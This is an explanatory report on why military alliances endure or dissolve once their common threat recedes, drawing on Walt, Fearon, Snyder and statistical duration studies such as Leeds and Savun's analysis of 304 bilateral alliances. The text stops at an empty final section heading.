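# Why alliances endure or dissolve once their common threat recedes

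## What is an alliance, and why might it need an enemy?

A military alliance is an agreement between states to help one another in war. Governments usually make such agreements with a particular enemy in mind. A long-standing claim in the study of international politics is that states ally because of a common threat, meaning an outside power whose strength and intentions alarm them all, and part once that threat has gone.

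The American political scientist Stephen Walt has listed several alliances that dissolved after their common threat receded: Austria and Prussia after their joint war on Denmark in 1864, Britain and France after the First World War, the United States and the Soviet Union after the Second, and China and Vietnam after American forces left Vietnam. Davis, in *Victims of Success?*, a research report for NATO, quotes this list and similar statements by other scholars, and remarks that the claim that alliances dissolve without a common threat became received wisdom with little empirical research behind it. Some alliances fit this claim less easily. NATO, which twelve states founded in 1949 to hold off the Soviet Union, continued after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The alliance between England and Portugal has lasted some 600 years, by estimates that Walt (1997) mentions in *Why alliances endure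 or collapse*.

### Alliances, alignments and coalitions

In the strict sense, an alliance is a formal agreement between independent states to cooperate militarily. This definition closely follows the wording of the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions dataset, a standard source for statistical work, as reproduced by the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg.

The commitments allies make vary in strength. *Wartime Alliances versus Coalition Warfare* (Weitsman, 2010) distinguishes six levels, from benevolent neutrality to unconditional help with integrated forces and a command structure planned in advance. Another widely used dataset, Correlates of War's *Formal Alliances (v4.1)*, covers 1816 to 2012 and sorts treaties into defence pacts, neutrality or non-aggression pacts, and ententes, which only require the signatories to consult. Two states can sign a non-aggression pact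 without sharing an enemy, so a count that includes such pacts is a poor test of whether alliances need a common enemy.

"Alignment" is a wider term than "alliance" because it includes states that support each other's security without a treaty. Wilkins (2011), in *‘Alignment’, not ‘alliance’*, argues that scholars often write "alliance" where "alignment" would be more accurate. Walt deliberately uses "alliance" for both, because a treaty is often a poor guide to how committed its signatories are. His point about commitment is fair, but an informal understanding has no clear end date, which is a serious drawback when studying why alliances end. In this report, "alliance" therefore means the formal kind from here on, except when discussing Walt's wider usage.

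Weitsman defines a wartime coalition as an ad hoc arrangement for one mission, which dissolves when the mission is complete, whereas members of an alliance usually expect it to outlast any particular war. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States assembled a coalition in which 38 countries supplied nearly 800,000 troops. Syria fought on the American side without becoming an American ally. In Morey (2018), allies are states that made a formal promise before the war, while coalition partners are states that fight on the same side. Weitsman concedes that the two overlap in practice, because many members of recent American coalitions were also treaty allies of the United States. The distinction still matters here, because counting a coalition made for one war as an alliance makes the claim that allies part after victory true almost by definition.

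### Anarchy, power, threat and promises

The claim rests on four ideas. One is anarchy, which in this field means that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, not that their relations are chaotic. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, less than two years after the two governments had agreed to divide Poland. Stalin could fight back, but no court could make Germany withdraw its army.

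Balance of power is the tendency of states with no government above them to combine against the strongest, since a state able to dominate the rest would endanger their independence. Republican France and tsarist Russia had very different politics, but both bordered a powerful Germany, and in 1894 they formed a defensive alliance against it. *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, an article in *International Security*, argues that balance-of-power theory does not apply everywhere, and that the absence of a coalition against the United States after the Cold War is therefore not a puzzle for the theory.

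Walt's amendment, the balance of threat, is that states combine against the most threatening power, which need not be the strongest. How threatening a state is depends on its relative power, how near it is, how well its forces are suited to attack, and what others believe it intends. In 1907 Eyre Crowe, an official at the British Foreign Office, called a powerful Germany a blessing to the world so long as it respected the rights of others, and warned that Britain would oppose it at the first sign of harm to British interests. German power was the same in both cases, so Crowe's judgement depended on German conduct.

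A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns might have preferred giving up the islands to fighting, but they believed that Stalin would use the gain to press for more, and he had no way to commit not to. They refused, and a war followed that both sides had wished to avoid. Powell (2006) makes clear that a commitment problem requires both that the parties cannot bind themselves and that at least one of them has an incentive to renege. Under anarchy, states are commonly unable to bind themselves, but the incentive to renege comes and goes.

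### Why victory should divide the victors

Scholars who expect allies to part after a victory give two reasons, and Davis sets out both.

The victors quarrel over how to divide what they have won, such as territory or resources. During the war, each of them gains from the enemy's losses. William Riker argued that afterwards there is no loser left to take from, so one victor can get a larger share only if another gets a smaller one. Kenneth Waltz, the leading modern theorist of the balance of power, added that insecure states care about who gains more, even when all of them gain. If two states split the gains two to one, the state with the larger share may use the difference against the other. Robert Jervis thought this explained why the European powers preferred for so long to preserve the Ottoman Empire, because they could not find a way to divide it evenly.

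The other reason is that the victors become the greatest remaining danger to one another. With their common enemy defeated, they now have the largest armies. Even a friendly government cannot guarantee what its successors will want. So the allies begin to arm and look for partners against one another, and the alliance dissolves.

The strength of the argument that an alliance needs an enemy depends on whether states balance against power or against threat. If they balance against power alone, the victors have to turn on each other, because some state is always the strongest. If they balance against threat, the enemy's fall removes a reason for staying together, but it gives the allies no reason to fear one another unless some of them are also close by, armed for attack or apparently hostile. The usual argument shifts from one theory to the other, and it is considerably weaker under the second.

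There is a further gap. Fearon points out that war is costly, so there will generally be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Anarchy alone does not explain why they fail to reach it. A shift in power can. In his model two states bargain over the same prize in every period. State A is rising: it would win a war with probability *p₁* today and with a higher probability, *p₂*, from the next period on. War costs state B an amount *c*, and both states value each period at a fraction *δ* of the one before. Once A is stronger it will demand more, and it cannot credibly promise otherwise. B does better to fight at once whenever

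*δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²*

For example, suppose the prize is worth 1 in each period, *δ* is 0.9, *c* is 1, and A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Fighting now is worth 4 to B. Peace is worth at most 2.8, even if A hands over the whole prize in the first period, because A will take four fifths of it in every later period. If A's chance stayed at 0.5, peace could be worth up to 4.6 to B, and the two could settle. B fights because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if it never expects A to attack.

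Fearon's argument about rivals also applies to victors who emerge from a war with unequal prospects. Territory is often a source of military strength, so the way the victors divide it changes how each will fare in the next dispute, and a concession that looks small today may later leave the state that made it much weaker. In the same model, however, a rising state can limit or give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since a power that gained land was expected to let the others make matching gains.

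### What ends alliances and what preserves them

Walt's article lists the forces that hold alliances together and those that end them. He ranks a change in the threat as the most important reason alliances end. The enemy may weaken, or the allies may decide that it is less hostile than they had thought. One of the allies may itself become the threat, as Germany did when its growing power and apparent ambitions helped to bring Britain, France and Russia together between 1902 and 1907. Members may also find other ways to protect themselves while the enemy remains. Some experts expected nuclear weapons to make great-power alliances obsolete in this way, which Walt considers an exaggeration. He considers offensive alliances generally more fragile than defensive ones, because defeating the target removes their purpose and leaves the allies with spoils to quarrel over.

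Allies also leave when an alliance loses credibility, either because they conclude that it is too weak to protect them or because they suspect that their partners will not come to their aid, a fear that scholars call abandonment. The First Coalition against revolutionary France broke up after French victories in 1794 and 1795 persuaded Spain, Prussia and others that resistance was hopeless, even though those victories had made France more dangerous. The end of an alliance is therefore not enough to show that it lacked an enemy.

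Domestic change can end an alliance even when the threat has not changed. Revolutionaries rarely feel bound by the promises of the government they overthrew. The Bolsheviks, for example, made a separate peace with Germany soon after taking power in Russia. Politicians may also find the alliance a useful target, as New Zealand's did in the mid-1980s when they barred American warships unless the United States certified that they carried no nuclear weapons.

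Against these forces Walt sets five that preserve alliances:

- A strong leader can pay more than its share of the costs, reward loyalty and punish departure. The Soviet Union did the last of these by force in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968.
- Concern for credibility can keep a state in an alliance of little value, because leaving might unsettle its other allies.
- Domestic interests, such as an ethnic lobby or a military with budgets to defend, can sustain an alliance that no longer serves the country as a whole. Walt thinks this rare and fragile.
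- Institutions create staff whose careers depend on the alliance, and also joint forces and procedures that cost less to keep than they did to build.
- Shared ideology can reduce quarrels, and in a few cases the members may come to see themselves as one community. Walt doubts that this had happened even within NATO.

Walt's list of factors is useful, but it predicts very little. Credibility, domestic politics and ideology each appear both as reasons alliances last and as reasons they dissolve, so a reader could use the list to explain almost any outcome afterwards. Walt also forecast that the Cold War alliances would eventually dissolve, and Waltz called NATO "a disappearing thing", but neither said how long it would take, so no amount of survival can refute their predictions.

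Better evidence would have to show whether alliances end more often after a threat recedes than while it lasts. Many alliances end for other reasons, and a list of victors who fell out does not provide that comparison. The evidence would also have to show what the victors fell out over. Davis adds that they may have disagreed about the principles on which the peace should rest, which is easy to mistake for a quarrel over spoils. Where an alliance survived, the evidence would have to separate the possible reasons. NATO after 1991 had a dominant leader, elaborate institutions and broadly shared political values at the same time, so we cannot tell from its survival which of them it needed.

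### Four outcomes

An alliance that has lost its enemy can end in at least four ways, or appear not to end, so "endure or dissolve" is too coarse a distinction.

An alliance can end by lapsing or by rupturing into war between its members. Prussia and Italy allied in 1866 to fight Austria, and their alliance lapsed when that war ended, without any fighting between them. Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece fought the Ottoman Empire together as members of the Balkan League, but about a month after the peace of May 1913, Bulgaria was at war with the other two. Of these two cases, only the Balkan League supports the argument that allies turn on each other over spoils and mutual fear, because an alliance can lapse simply when its members stop benefiting from it.

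Survival can also take different forms. An alliance may adopt a new purpose, as NATO did when it intervened in Bosnia in 1995. Or its strongest member may absorb the rest, as happened in the Delian League, a group of Greek cities that joined to fight Persia and became subjects of Athens. Ships and money still flowed through the league, so it seemed to endure, but by the strict definition it had ceased to be an alliance because its members were no longer independent.

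Walt warns that ministers can go on meeting and issuing communiqués long after an alliance has lost its basis, and that its members may discover this only when they need the alliance. An enemy can also seem to be gone when it is not. A beaten power that might recover still poses some threat, so allies who stay together to watch it have not yet lost their enemy.

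## Why do allies fear each other while the enemy is still there?

An alliance can come under strain long before its enemy is beaten. Each member relies on promises that its partners may break, and each may be dragged into quarrels that its partners start. The political scientist Glenn Snyder called this problem the alliance security dilemma. His paper *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) illustrates it with the European powers between 1904 and 1914 and with NATO in the early 1980s. His book *Alliance Politics* (1997) develops the idea further and examines twenty-two episodes of bargaining between allies before the First World War.

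### Support an ally or hold back?

When an ally is in a dispute with the common enemy, a government must decide how firmly to back it. Firm support reassures the ally, which then has little reason to look for other partners. But an ally that is sure of help may refuse to compromise, or may provoke the enemy. Either can pull its supporter into a war over something the supporter cares little about, which is called entrapment. Benson (2012), in *Time Consistency and Entrapment*, compares the ally's position to moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when somebody else bears part of the loss.

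An ally that receives only weak support may have to fight alone, so it is more likely to be careful. But it may also decide that the alliance is worthless and abandon its partner by coming to terms with the enemy. A government that reduces one danger therefore tends to increase the other.

The choice is harder because the enemy is watching too. Snyder points out that a government has more influence over its ally when its commitment is vague, but more influence over its enemy when the commitment is firm and explicit. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, faced this problem in July 1914. Britain had understandings with France and Russia but no formal alliance with either. Grey wanted to restrain them without losing them, but he also wanted to deter Germany and not provoke it. He did warn Germany clearly, but too late to affect its decisions. Historians still disagree about whether a plain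 statement either way would have prevented the war.

### Dependence, interests and other partners

How much a government fears each danger depends partly on how much it needs its ally. Snyder distinguishes direct dependence, the need for an ally's help in one's own defence, from indirect dependence, the interest in keeping the ally out of the enemy's hands. Before 1914, Austria needed German help against Russia. Germany could defend itself against Russia, but only as long as Russia had not conquered Austria. As the stronger partner, Germany could threaten to withhold its help, but carrying out the threat would have badly hurt Germany itself.

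The ally that needs the other less can usually ask for more. France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, so France tightened the alliance by increasing its own commitment. In its relationship with Britain, France was the less dependent partner and obtained a firmer commitment from the British.

Shared interests reduce the danger of entrapment, because a state that fights for its own interests has not been entrapped. But a common enemy does not guarantee shared interests. For example, two states may both fear Germany while only one cares who controls the Balkans.

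Allies also fear each other more when they have other possible partners. In a multipolar system, one with several great powers, an unhappy ally can go elsewhere. Grey understood that the tightening ties between Britain, France and Russia alarmed Germany, but he feared that Russia and France would desert Britain if he tried to conciliate the Germans. During the Cold War there were only two superpowers. Western Europe had no realistic alternative to the United States, and the United States could not let the Soviet Union take Western Europe. Snyder concluded that both fears were weaker in this bipolar system, and that NATO's members kept quarrelling largely because they could do so with little risk to the alliance. If he is right, open disputes between allies are weak evidence that their alliance is about to end.

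A weak ally with no other protector can fear both losing its ally and being drawn into a war. Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, studied South Korea during three nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea, in 1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18. South Korea depended on American protection, but American military action against the North could have brought war to its own territory. Its governments consulted closely with Washington, sought support from other countries and offered North Korea inducements to negotiate. Peh and colleagues argue that South Korea was trying to prevent a war without losing its ally, although its behavior could look like wavering to an outsider.

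### The same alliance with a smaller threat

In 1912 France was allied with Russia, which was Austria's rival in the Balkans. France had little at stake there, but Germany backed Austria, and France needed a Russian army on Germany's eastern border. If France supported Russia firmly, it might have to fight Germany over a Balkan quarrel. If it held back, Russia might settle with Germany and leave France to face the German army alone. France strengthened its commitment to Russia.

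Now imagine Germany had become much weaker. Each invented number below is the probability of a misfortune for France multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale where facing a strong Germany alone counts as 100.

| France's situation and choice | Abandonment | Entrapment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Germany, firm support | 5% × 100 = 5 | 30% × 40 = 12 | 17 |
| Strong Germany, weak support | 25% × 100 = 25 | 10% × 40 = 4 | 29 |
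| Weak Germany, firm support | 10% × 20 = 2 | 40% × 30 = 12 | 14 |
| Weak Germany, weak support | 40% × 20 = 8 | 10% × 30 = 3 | 11 |

France does better to support Russia firmly when Germany is strong and to hold back when Germany is weak. When Germany weakens, Russia is more likely to leave the alliance because it needs France less too, but its departure would do France much less harm. France therefore fears abandonment less, even though it is more likely, and entrapment becomes the larger worry. A war would harm France less than before, but Russia has less to fear from Germany and may take more risks in the Balkans, and France gets less from the alliance in return for running those risks.

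If France then reduces its support, Russia has even less reason to stay, and the alliance may lapse even though neither country has threatened the other. Neither of the fears Snyder describes is a fear that an ally will attack, so his dilemma explains how allies drift apart better than how they come to fight.

Different numbers would change the result. Without strong German backing, Austria might have given way in the Balkans. War would then have become unlikely, both fears would have faded, and France could have kept the alliance without giving up much. A fading threat may also affect the two allies differently. A distant great power may feel safe once its main rival has gone, while a smaller ally that still has a dangerous neighbour would fear abandonment more.

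### How often allies abandon each other in war

Researchers usually measure abandonment by checking whether states acted in wars where a treaty obliged them to. Early studies found that states honoured only about a quarter of their alliances. Leeds and other researchers then looked more closely at what the treaties required. In 1971, for example, the United States did not defend Pakistan, its partner in the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, when India attacked. That treaty obliged the United States to act only against communist aggression, so its inaction did not violate the treaty, although a separate 1959 agreement did commit it to Pakistan's defence. Taking such terms into account, Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states fulfilled their commitments about 75 percent of the time.

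Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the count to 2003 in a 2018 reassessment, and the rate fell to 50 percent. Storm's 2023 report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, *Measuring alliance reliability*, gives their results for defence pacts. States honoured 41 percent of these over the whole period and 14 percent (6 of 43) from 1945 onward, which implies about 61 percent (36 of 59) before 1945. By this count, the United States honoured none of its defence commitments after 1945.

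Storm gives good reasons to distrust the later figure. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted an ally as having helped only if it joined the war, which meant contributing at least 1,000 troops or losing at least 100 soldiers in battle. When China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958, the United States sent ships and arms but did not go to war, so they counted the case as a violation. The United States had also promised to defend both El Salvador and Honduras, which fought each other in 1969. It could not have fought for one without fighting against the other, yet they counted the war as two separate tests of American reliability.

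The sample is also unusual. Only 19 percent of the defence pacts active between 1945 and 2003 faced a test of this kind, compared with 53 percent in the earlier period. Pacts that deter every attack are never counted, and enemies have good reason to attack states whose allies look unreliable, so the pacts that are tested are probably weaker than average. Nieman and Gibler similarly argue that democracies may seem to be better allies only because they tend to be in peaceful regions, where nobody asks them to keep their promises.

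*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) provides the best current estimate. Using updated data and several ways of counting, it finds that about two-thirds of alliances were honoured over two centuries. It also finds lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases account for the low rate in that group. Reliability may really have declined, but the 14 percent figure greatly exaggerates the decline.

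About a third of alliances therefore failed in wars that invoked them. But these rates are weak evidence about desertion later in a war, because the coding rule that Storm quotes requires an ally to fight on its partner's side but sets no minimum time. A state that joined and then made a separate peace, as Russia did in 1918, could still count as having kept its promise.

### How often allies entrap each other

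Entrapment seems to be much rarer, at least for the United States. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined how far alliance commitments had drawn the country into each of its military conflicts since 1948. Although the United States had more than 60 allies, he found only five apparent cases of entrapment: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. In all five, American leaders had other important reasons to act, or the United States or its allies limited the fighting. He also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which the United States broke a commitment or restrained an ally.

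One explanation, proposed by Tongfi Kim in 2011, is that strong states protect themselves when they write the treaty. Leppo's 2025 dissertation, *Crafting Commitment*, describes how the United States sought a vague treaty with the Philippines in 1951, while the Philippines, fearing abandonment, pressed for precise promises. The Philippines got a treaty after dropping its demands for larger reparations from Japan, but not the guarantee it wanted.

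How rare entrapment looks depends on how one defines it. Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research for the RAND Corporation in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* and found no known case in which an American commitment emboldened an ally to behave aggressively and the United States then had to fight for it. They distinguished this from entanglement, in which a state fights to protect its reputation for keeping promises or because it has adopted an ally's interests as its own. They concluded that entanglement contributed to American wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya and to two crises in the Taiwan Strait. Some of these would count as entrapment under a broader definition, which covers being drawn into a conflict over interests one does not share.

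Onea (2024) argues in *How to entrap your protector* that scholars have dismissed the danger of entrapment too quickly. He argues that a weak state can entrap a strong one when its loyalty gives the protector an advantage over rival powers, and when the arrangement is informal, so the protector's commitment has no clear limit. His example is the Ottoman Empire, which drew Britain towards the Crimean War in the 1850s. A study of formal treaties would leave out informal arrangements like this one.

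The American record is also a poor guide to the risks for weaker states. A superpower can usually refuse to follow an ally into war, but a small country with foreign bases on its soil may not be able to. Kim himself described Japan's fear in the late 1950s that the American bases there would draw it into a war with the Soviet Union or China. Some evidence suggests that strong promises encourage risk-taking, but it is hard to interpret. Leppo found that bilateral defence pacts with more precise terms and closer military integration were associated with more conflict. These pacts may have emboldened allies, or states that already expected a war may have insisted on stronger pacts.

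Entrapment may be rare partly because governments fear it and take precautions, such as loopholes that let a strong state stay out of a war. But those loopholes also give its weaker ally reason to doubt that help will come. Henry argues in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* that other allies will welcome the United States abandoning one of its partners if they fear escalation more than American disloyalty. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, for example, Australia, Canada and New Zealand urged the United States to make the Chinese Nationalists, its allies on Taiwan, withdraw from the disputed offshore islands.

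## What do statistical studies find ends alliances?

An ally can keep its promise in war and still leave the alliance a year later, so how long alliances last needs separate study. Duffield (2012), in *Alliances*, reports that about 263 defensive alliances that existed between 1815 and 2003 lasted 13.4 years on average. Those that provided only for defence averaged 15.1 years, and those that also provided for attack averaged 8.2. Only four of the 14 purely offensive alliances on record lasted more than two years, which fits Walt's view that offensive alliances are more fragile.

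Duffield also observes that major wars end many alliances. Of roughly 40 alliances formed before 1870, two outlived the wars of German unification. Only two of the alliances that existed before the First World War remained after it, and only five of those formed before the Second World War remained in 1945. But an alliance can end in a major war because a member is conquered, because a member turns against its allies, or because an old enemy is gone. To distinguish these causes, researchers compare many alliances year by year.

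### How duration studies work

The basic quantity in a duration study is the hazard rate, the chance that an alliance ends in a particular period if it has lasted until then. Suppose researchers follow ten alliances from the year each began. They began in different years, so some are older than others when the records stop.

| Year of life | In force at start | Broken | Expired on schedule | Records stop | Hazard of breaking |
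|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 17% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 25% |

One alliance breaks in every year of life, yet the hazard rises from 10 to 25 percent because fewer alliances are left.

For four of the ten, the records stop while the alliance is still in force. Statisticians call such cases censored. Leaving them out would make alliances look shorter-lived than they are, so a duration study counts each as a survivor for as long as the records run. Simple averages cannot make this adjustment. Duffield found a mean life of 8.7 years for 1815–1865 and 17.7 years for 1945–1995, but the real difference is probably larger, because more than a third of the purely defensive alliances from the later period were still in force in 2003.

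An alliance that has expired can no longer be broken, so a competing-risks analysis estimates a separate hazard for each kind of ending. When it estimates the hazard of breaking, it treats an expired alliance as censored on the day it expired. This assumes that the risks are independent of one another after accounting for measured factors. That is doubtful here, because a government that wants to leave has little reason to break a treaty that will run out next year.

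### Two early studies

In 1991 the political scientist James Morrow argued that many alliances are exchanges rather than just a pooling of strength against a threat. In these exchanges, a major power protects a minor one and gets something else in return, such as military bases. He found that alliances between a major and a minor power lasted longer than alliances between equals, and that alliances were more likely to end while their members' power was changing. If he was right about the exchange, the major power has a reason to stay after the enemy has gone, because the bases are still useful, but the minor power has less reason to stay, since it may no longer need the protection.

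Bennett (1997), in *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984*, tested four explanations together on 207 alliances: pooled strength, Morrow's exchange, domestic politics, and the gradual growth of institutions. The results supported key parts of the exchange and domestic explanations. Pooled strength did worse. One of its predictions received some support, but another factor had a significant effect opposite to the one predicted.

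Leeds and Savun (2006) report in *Premature Alliance Termination* that Bennett found no support for a link between the end of alliances and changes in the allies' power relative to their enemies. He also found no significant effect of regime change and did not confirm that unequal alliances last longer.

That is poor evidence for the claim that alliances need an enemy, but it is not strong evidence against it either. Bennett identified a state's potential enemies by its past military disputes. Leeds and Savun object that alliances deter disputes, so a few quiet years may mean the alliance is deterring the enemy, not that the enemy has gone.

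Bennett also found that alliances became more likely to dissolve the longer they lasted, which counts against the idea that they grow stronger simply by becoming established. This is surprising because fragile alliances tend to end early and leave sturdier ones behind. That alone should make the rate of dissolution appear to fall with age, even if no alliance grew stronger. Fixed-term treaties may explain part of the rise, since they come up for renewal as they age.

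Both researchers divided each alliance's life into five-year periods and looked for changes within each one. This method can miss slow change. An ally that loses 5 percent of its power in each of four periods never declines sharply, but it ends up nearly a fifth weaker than when it signed. Leeds and Savun therefore compared each year with the year the alliance began.

### How 304 alliances ended

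Leeds and Savun followed 304 bilateral alliances, formed between 1816 and 1989, up to the end of 2001. They excluded treaties that promised only non-aggression. They also excluded alliances with more than two members, because members can leave those at different times.

| How the alliance ended | Number | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Violated | 105 | 8.8 |
| Renegotiated | 75 | 14.3 |
| Fulfilled | 47 | 7.9 |
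| A member lost its independence | 33 | 11.2 |
| Censored | 44 | – |

An alliance counted as violated if a member broke a major provision or cancelled the treaty early. It counted as renegotiated if the members changed their main obligations, for example from defending each other to only consulting, and as fulfilled if it ended on its scheduled date. It counted as ended by a member's loss of independence only if the loss came from outside the alliance, as when Germany invaded Britain's ally Poland in 1939. Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938 counted as a violation of their alliance because Germany was Austria's ally.

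About a third of the alliances studied ended when a member violated the terms. Some earlier researchers counted every ending as a broken promise, which greatly overstates how often allies betray each other. How long an alliance lasts is also a poor measure of good faith, since violated alliances lasted slightly longer on average than fulfilled ones.

The researchers dated the end of an alliance by official government declarations where they could. For example, Kenya took no active part in the war between Somalia and Ethiopia in 1977–78, although it had a defence pact with Ethiopia. The two governments reaffirmed the pact afterwards, so it counted as continuing. This rule avoids guesswork about what governments intend, but an alliance can remain in the data after losing its basis, which Walt warned sometimes happens.

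### What happens when the threat falls

Leeds and Savun measured the threat to a state as the share of world capabilities held by its neighbours and the major powers, the states most likely to fight it. They excluded its allies and any states with similar foreign policies. They counted the threat as reduced if this share had fallen by more than 30 percent for either member since the alliance began. For example, if the share was 20 percent when the treaty was signed, the threat counted as reduced once the share fell below 14 percent.

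They looked at three other changes. A member's power counted as changed if its share of world capabilities had risen or fallen by more than 10 percent. Its domestic institutions counted as changed if it had moved at least two points on a scale of democracy or autocracy. The third change was a new alliance between either member and an outside state.

Leeds and Savun give the percentages in the first column below, which cover violation and renegotiation together. The other two columns follow from their reported coefficients. "Not significant" means chance could easily have produced a result of that size.

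| Change | Violated or renegotiated | Violated | Renegotiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| New outside alliance | +226% | +119% | +520% |
| Changed power | +88% | +154% | +30%, not significant |
| Reduced threat | +62% | +37%, not significant | +67%, weakly significant |
| Changed institutions | +53% | +76% | +15%, not significant |

These are changes in the hazard, so their practical importance depends on the initial hazard. Suppose an alliance has a 5 percent chance each year of ending by violation or renegotiation, which is close to the average in this sample. A reduced threat would raise that to about 8 percent. After ten years, 43 percent of such alliances would have avoided both endings, compared with 60 percent if the threat had stayed the same.

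The estimate is also imprecise. The standard error that Leeds and Savun report gives the 62 percent increase a plausible range of about 14 to 132 percent. A reduced threat went with a higher hazard at every threshold they tried between 10 and 50 percent, but the effect was statistically significant only at 30 percent. They explain that they chose a fairly high threshold because measured threat is volatile, and at low thresholds most alliances would count as having seen a change. But the estimate was also most precise at 30 percent, so the result looks more secure than it is. The finding on changed power held at every threshold they tried from 5 to 30 percent.

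Leeds and Savun call their measure of threat "quite approximate and probably very noisy". Random errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so the true effect could be larger than 62 percent. A more basic problem is that the measure does not identify the common threat. Only 90 of the 304 treaties named a target, so the researchers added up every potentially hostile state around each member. The measure might therefore miss the collapse of a neighbour that two states had allied against if another hostile state had grown stronger. It also falls automatically when a state makes an alliance with a former enemy. In that case diplomacy has reduced the threat, and the enemy may be as strong as ever.

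Changed power and reduced threat are also hard to separate. Because power is measured as a share of the world total, an enemy's collapse raises every other state's share. If an enemy with 20 percent of world capabilities lost half of its capabilities, every other state's share would rise by about 11 percent, enough to count as a significant change in power. Some of the effect of losing an enemy may therefore appear in the table as an effect of changed power.

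The largest figure in the table, 226 percent for new outside alliances, is probably the most misleading. States sometimes look for a new ally because they already want to leave the old one. Leeds and Savun acknowledge this and think the figure reflects effects in both directions.

All these percentages come from the 2006 manuscript. A table reproduced in Chen's *Holding Hands While Parting Ways* (2016) confirms that the published article, Leeds and Savun's *Terminating Alliances* (2007), has the same number of alliances in each category. The article's abstract is about violation, and gives changed power, changed institutions and new outside alliances as examples of what makes it more likely. The abstract does not mention reduced threat, which is consistent with the manuscript's finding that reduced threat had no significant effect on violation.

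### Breaking a treaty, rewriting it or letting it expire

In the manuscript, the evidence that alliances are renegotiated after a threat falls is somewhat stronger than the evidence that they are violated, although the difference between the two estimates is small compared with their margins of error. If allies turned on each other once their enemy had gone, we would expect more violations. Renegotiation is often not a sign of a falling-out, since the new agreement was weaker in only 39 of the 75 cases.

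Chen describes how Britain and Japan, allies since 1902, revised and renewed their alliance in 1905, even though their common threat had receded and one ally had started to look dangerous to the other, the two conditions that are supposed to break up victorious allies. Japan was about to defeat Russia, so Britain no longer had to worry about a Russian advance in Manchuria, but it had begun to worry about what Japan intended in China. The two countries revised the treaty again in 1911 and remained allied until 1921.

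In a study of bilateral alliances from 1945 to 2001, Chen found that allies were more likely to revise their treaty when one of them publicly asked to, when they had fixed assets tied to the alliance, and when they had formed alliances with other states. Allies could also put off a dispute, as the United States and Taiwan did in the 1970s. Their alliance continued while tension between them grew.

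Fulfilled alliances pose a bigger problem for testing the claim. Leeds and Savun explain that an alliance usually ends in fulfilment because it has achieved its purpose, or because a member values it less and waits for the term to run out. Either could easily happen when an enemy disappears. But the 62 percent estimate covers only violation and renegotiation and treats fulfilled alliances as censored, so it leaves out many of the endings that would best fit the claim.

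Leeds and Savun analysed fulfilment separately and found that only changes in domestic institutions and promises of non-military cooperation had a significant effect on it. Reduced threat had no significant effect, but the analysis included only 47 fulfilled alliances and used a rough measure of threat, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

### Democracies, unequal allies and the terms of the treaty

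Leeds and Savun found that the hazard of violation was 59 percent lower for alliances between a major power and a minor power than for other alliances, whatever happened to the threat. This partly supports Morrow's finding that such alliances last longer, which Bennett had failed to confirm. The support is only partial because Morrow studied how long alliances last, however they end, and this result covers only violation.

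Democracy reduced the hazard of violation by 55 percent. The researchers counted zero, one or two democratic members in each alliance, so their coefficient implies a 55 percent reduction for one democracy and about 79 percent for two. Only 7 percent of the alliances had two, so the larger figure is based on few cases.

DiGiuseppe and Poast note in *Arms versus Democratic Allies* (2016) that research consistently finds democratic alliances to be more durable, but that the reasons remain uncertain. A popular explanation is that voters punish leaders who break promises, but some autocrats also depend on supporters who could remove them, and democratic leaders can often escape punishment by claiming that new information changed their minds. Michaela Mattes has proposed instead that a ratified defence pact becomes part of domestic law, which makes it hard for the next government to undo. Democracies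 are also more selective about their allies, so their alliances may last partly because they avoid the alliances most likely to fail.

Treaty terms also mattered. Promises to cooperate on other matters, such as trade or territorial settlements, reduced the hazard of violation by 62 percent. An ally that breaks such a treaty risks losing those benefits along with military support. A fixed term raised the hazard of renegotiation by 168 percent, probably because it gave members a regular occasion to revise their obligations. Formal ratification had no significant effect on violation.

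Leeds and Savun found that alliances with more peacetime military coordination, such as joint bases and integrated commands, were more likely to be violated. Each step up a three-level scale of coordination roughly doubled the hazard of violation. They had expected coordination to hold allies together and had no clear explanation for the result, but suggested that some ambitious agreements fail over their own provisions before they are fully in operation. In 1980, for example, Syria and Libya agreed to integrate their armed forces completely, but the agreement soon collapsed in disputes over how to carry it out.

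This result counts against the view that institutions preserve alliances, but it doesn't settle the matter. Two-thirds of the alliances in the sample had no explicit provisions for peacetime coordination, and the sample excluded multilateral alliances such as NATO, whose institutions are unusually extensive. Treaty terms may also reflect how well governments already get along. Governments may insist on close coordination when they distrust each other, and agree to cooperate on trade when they are friendly. If so, changing the terms might do little to change how long the alliance lasts. Leeds and Savun accept that their study cannot separate the effect of the terms from that of the underlying relationship.

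### New leaders with different supporters

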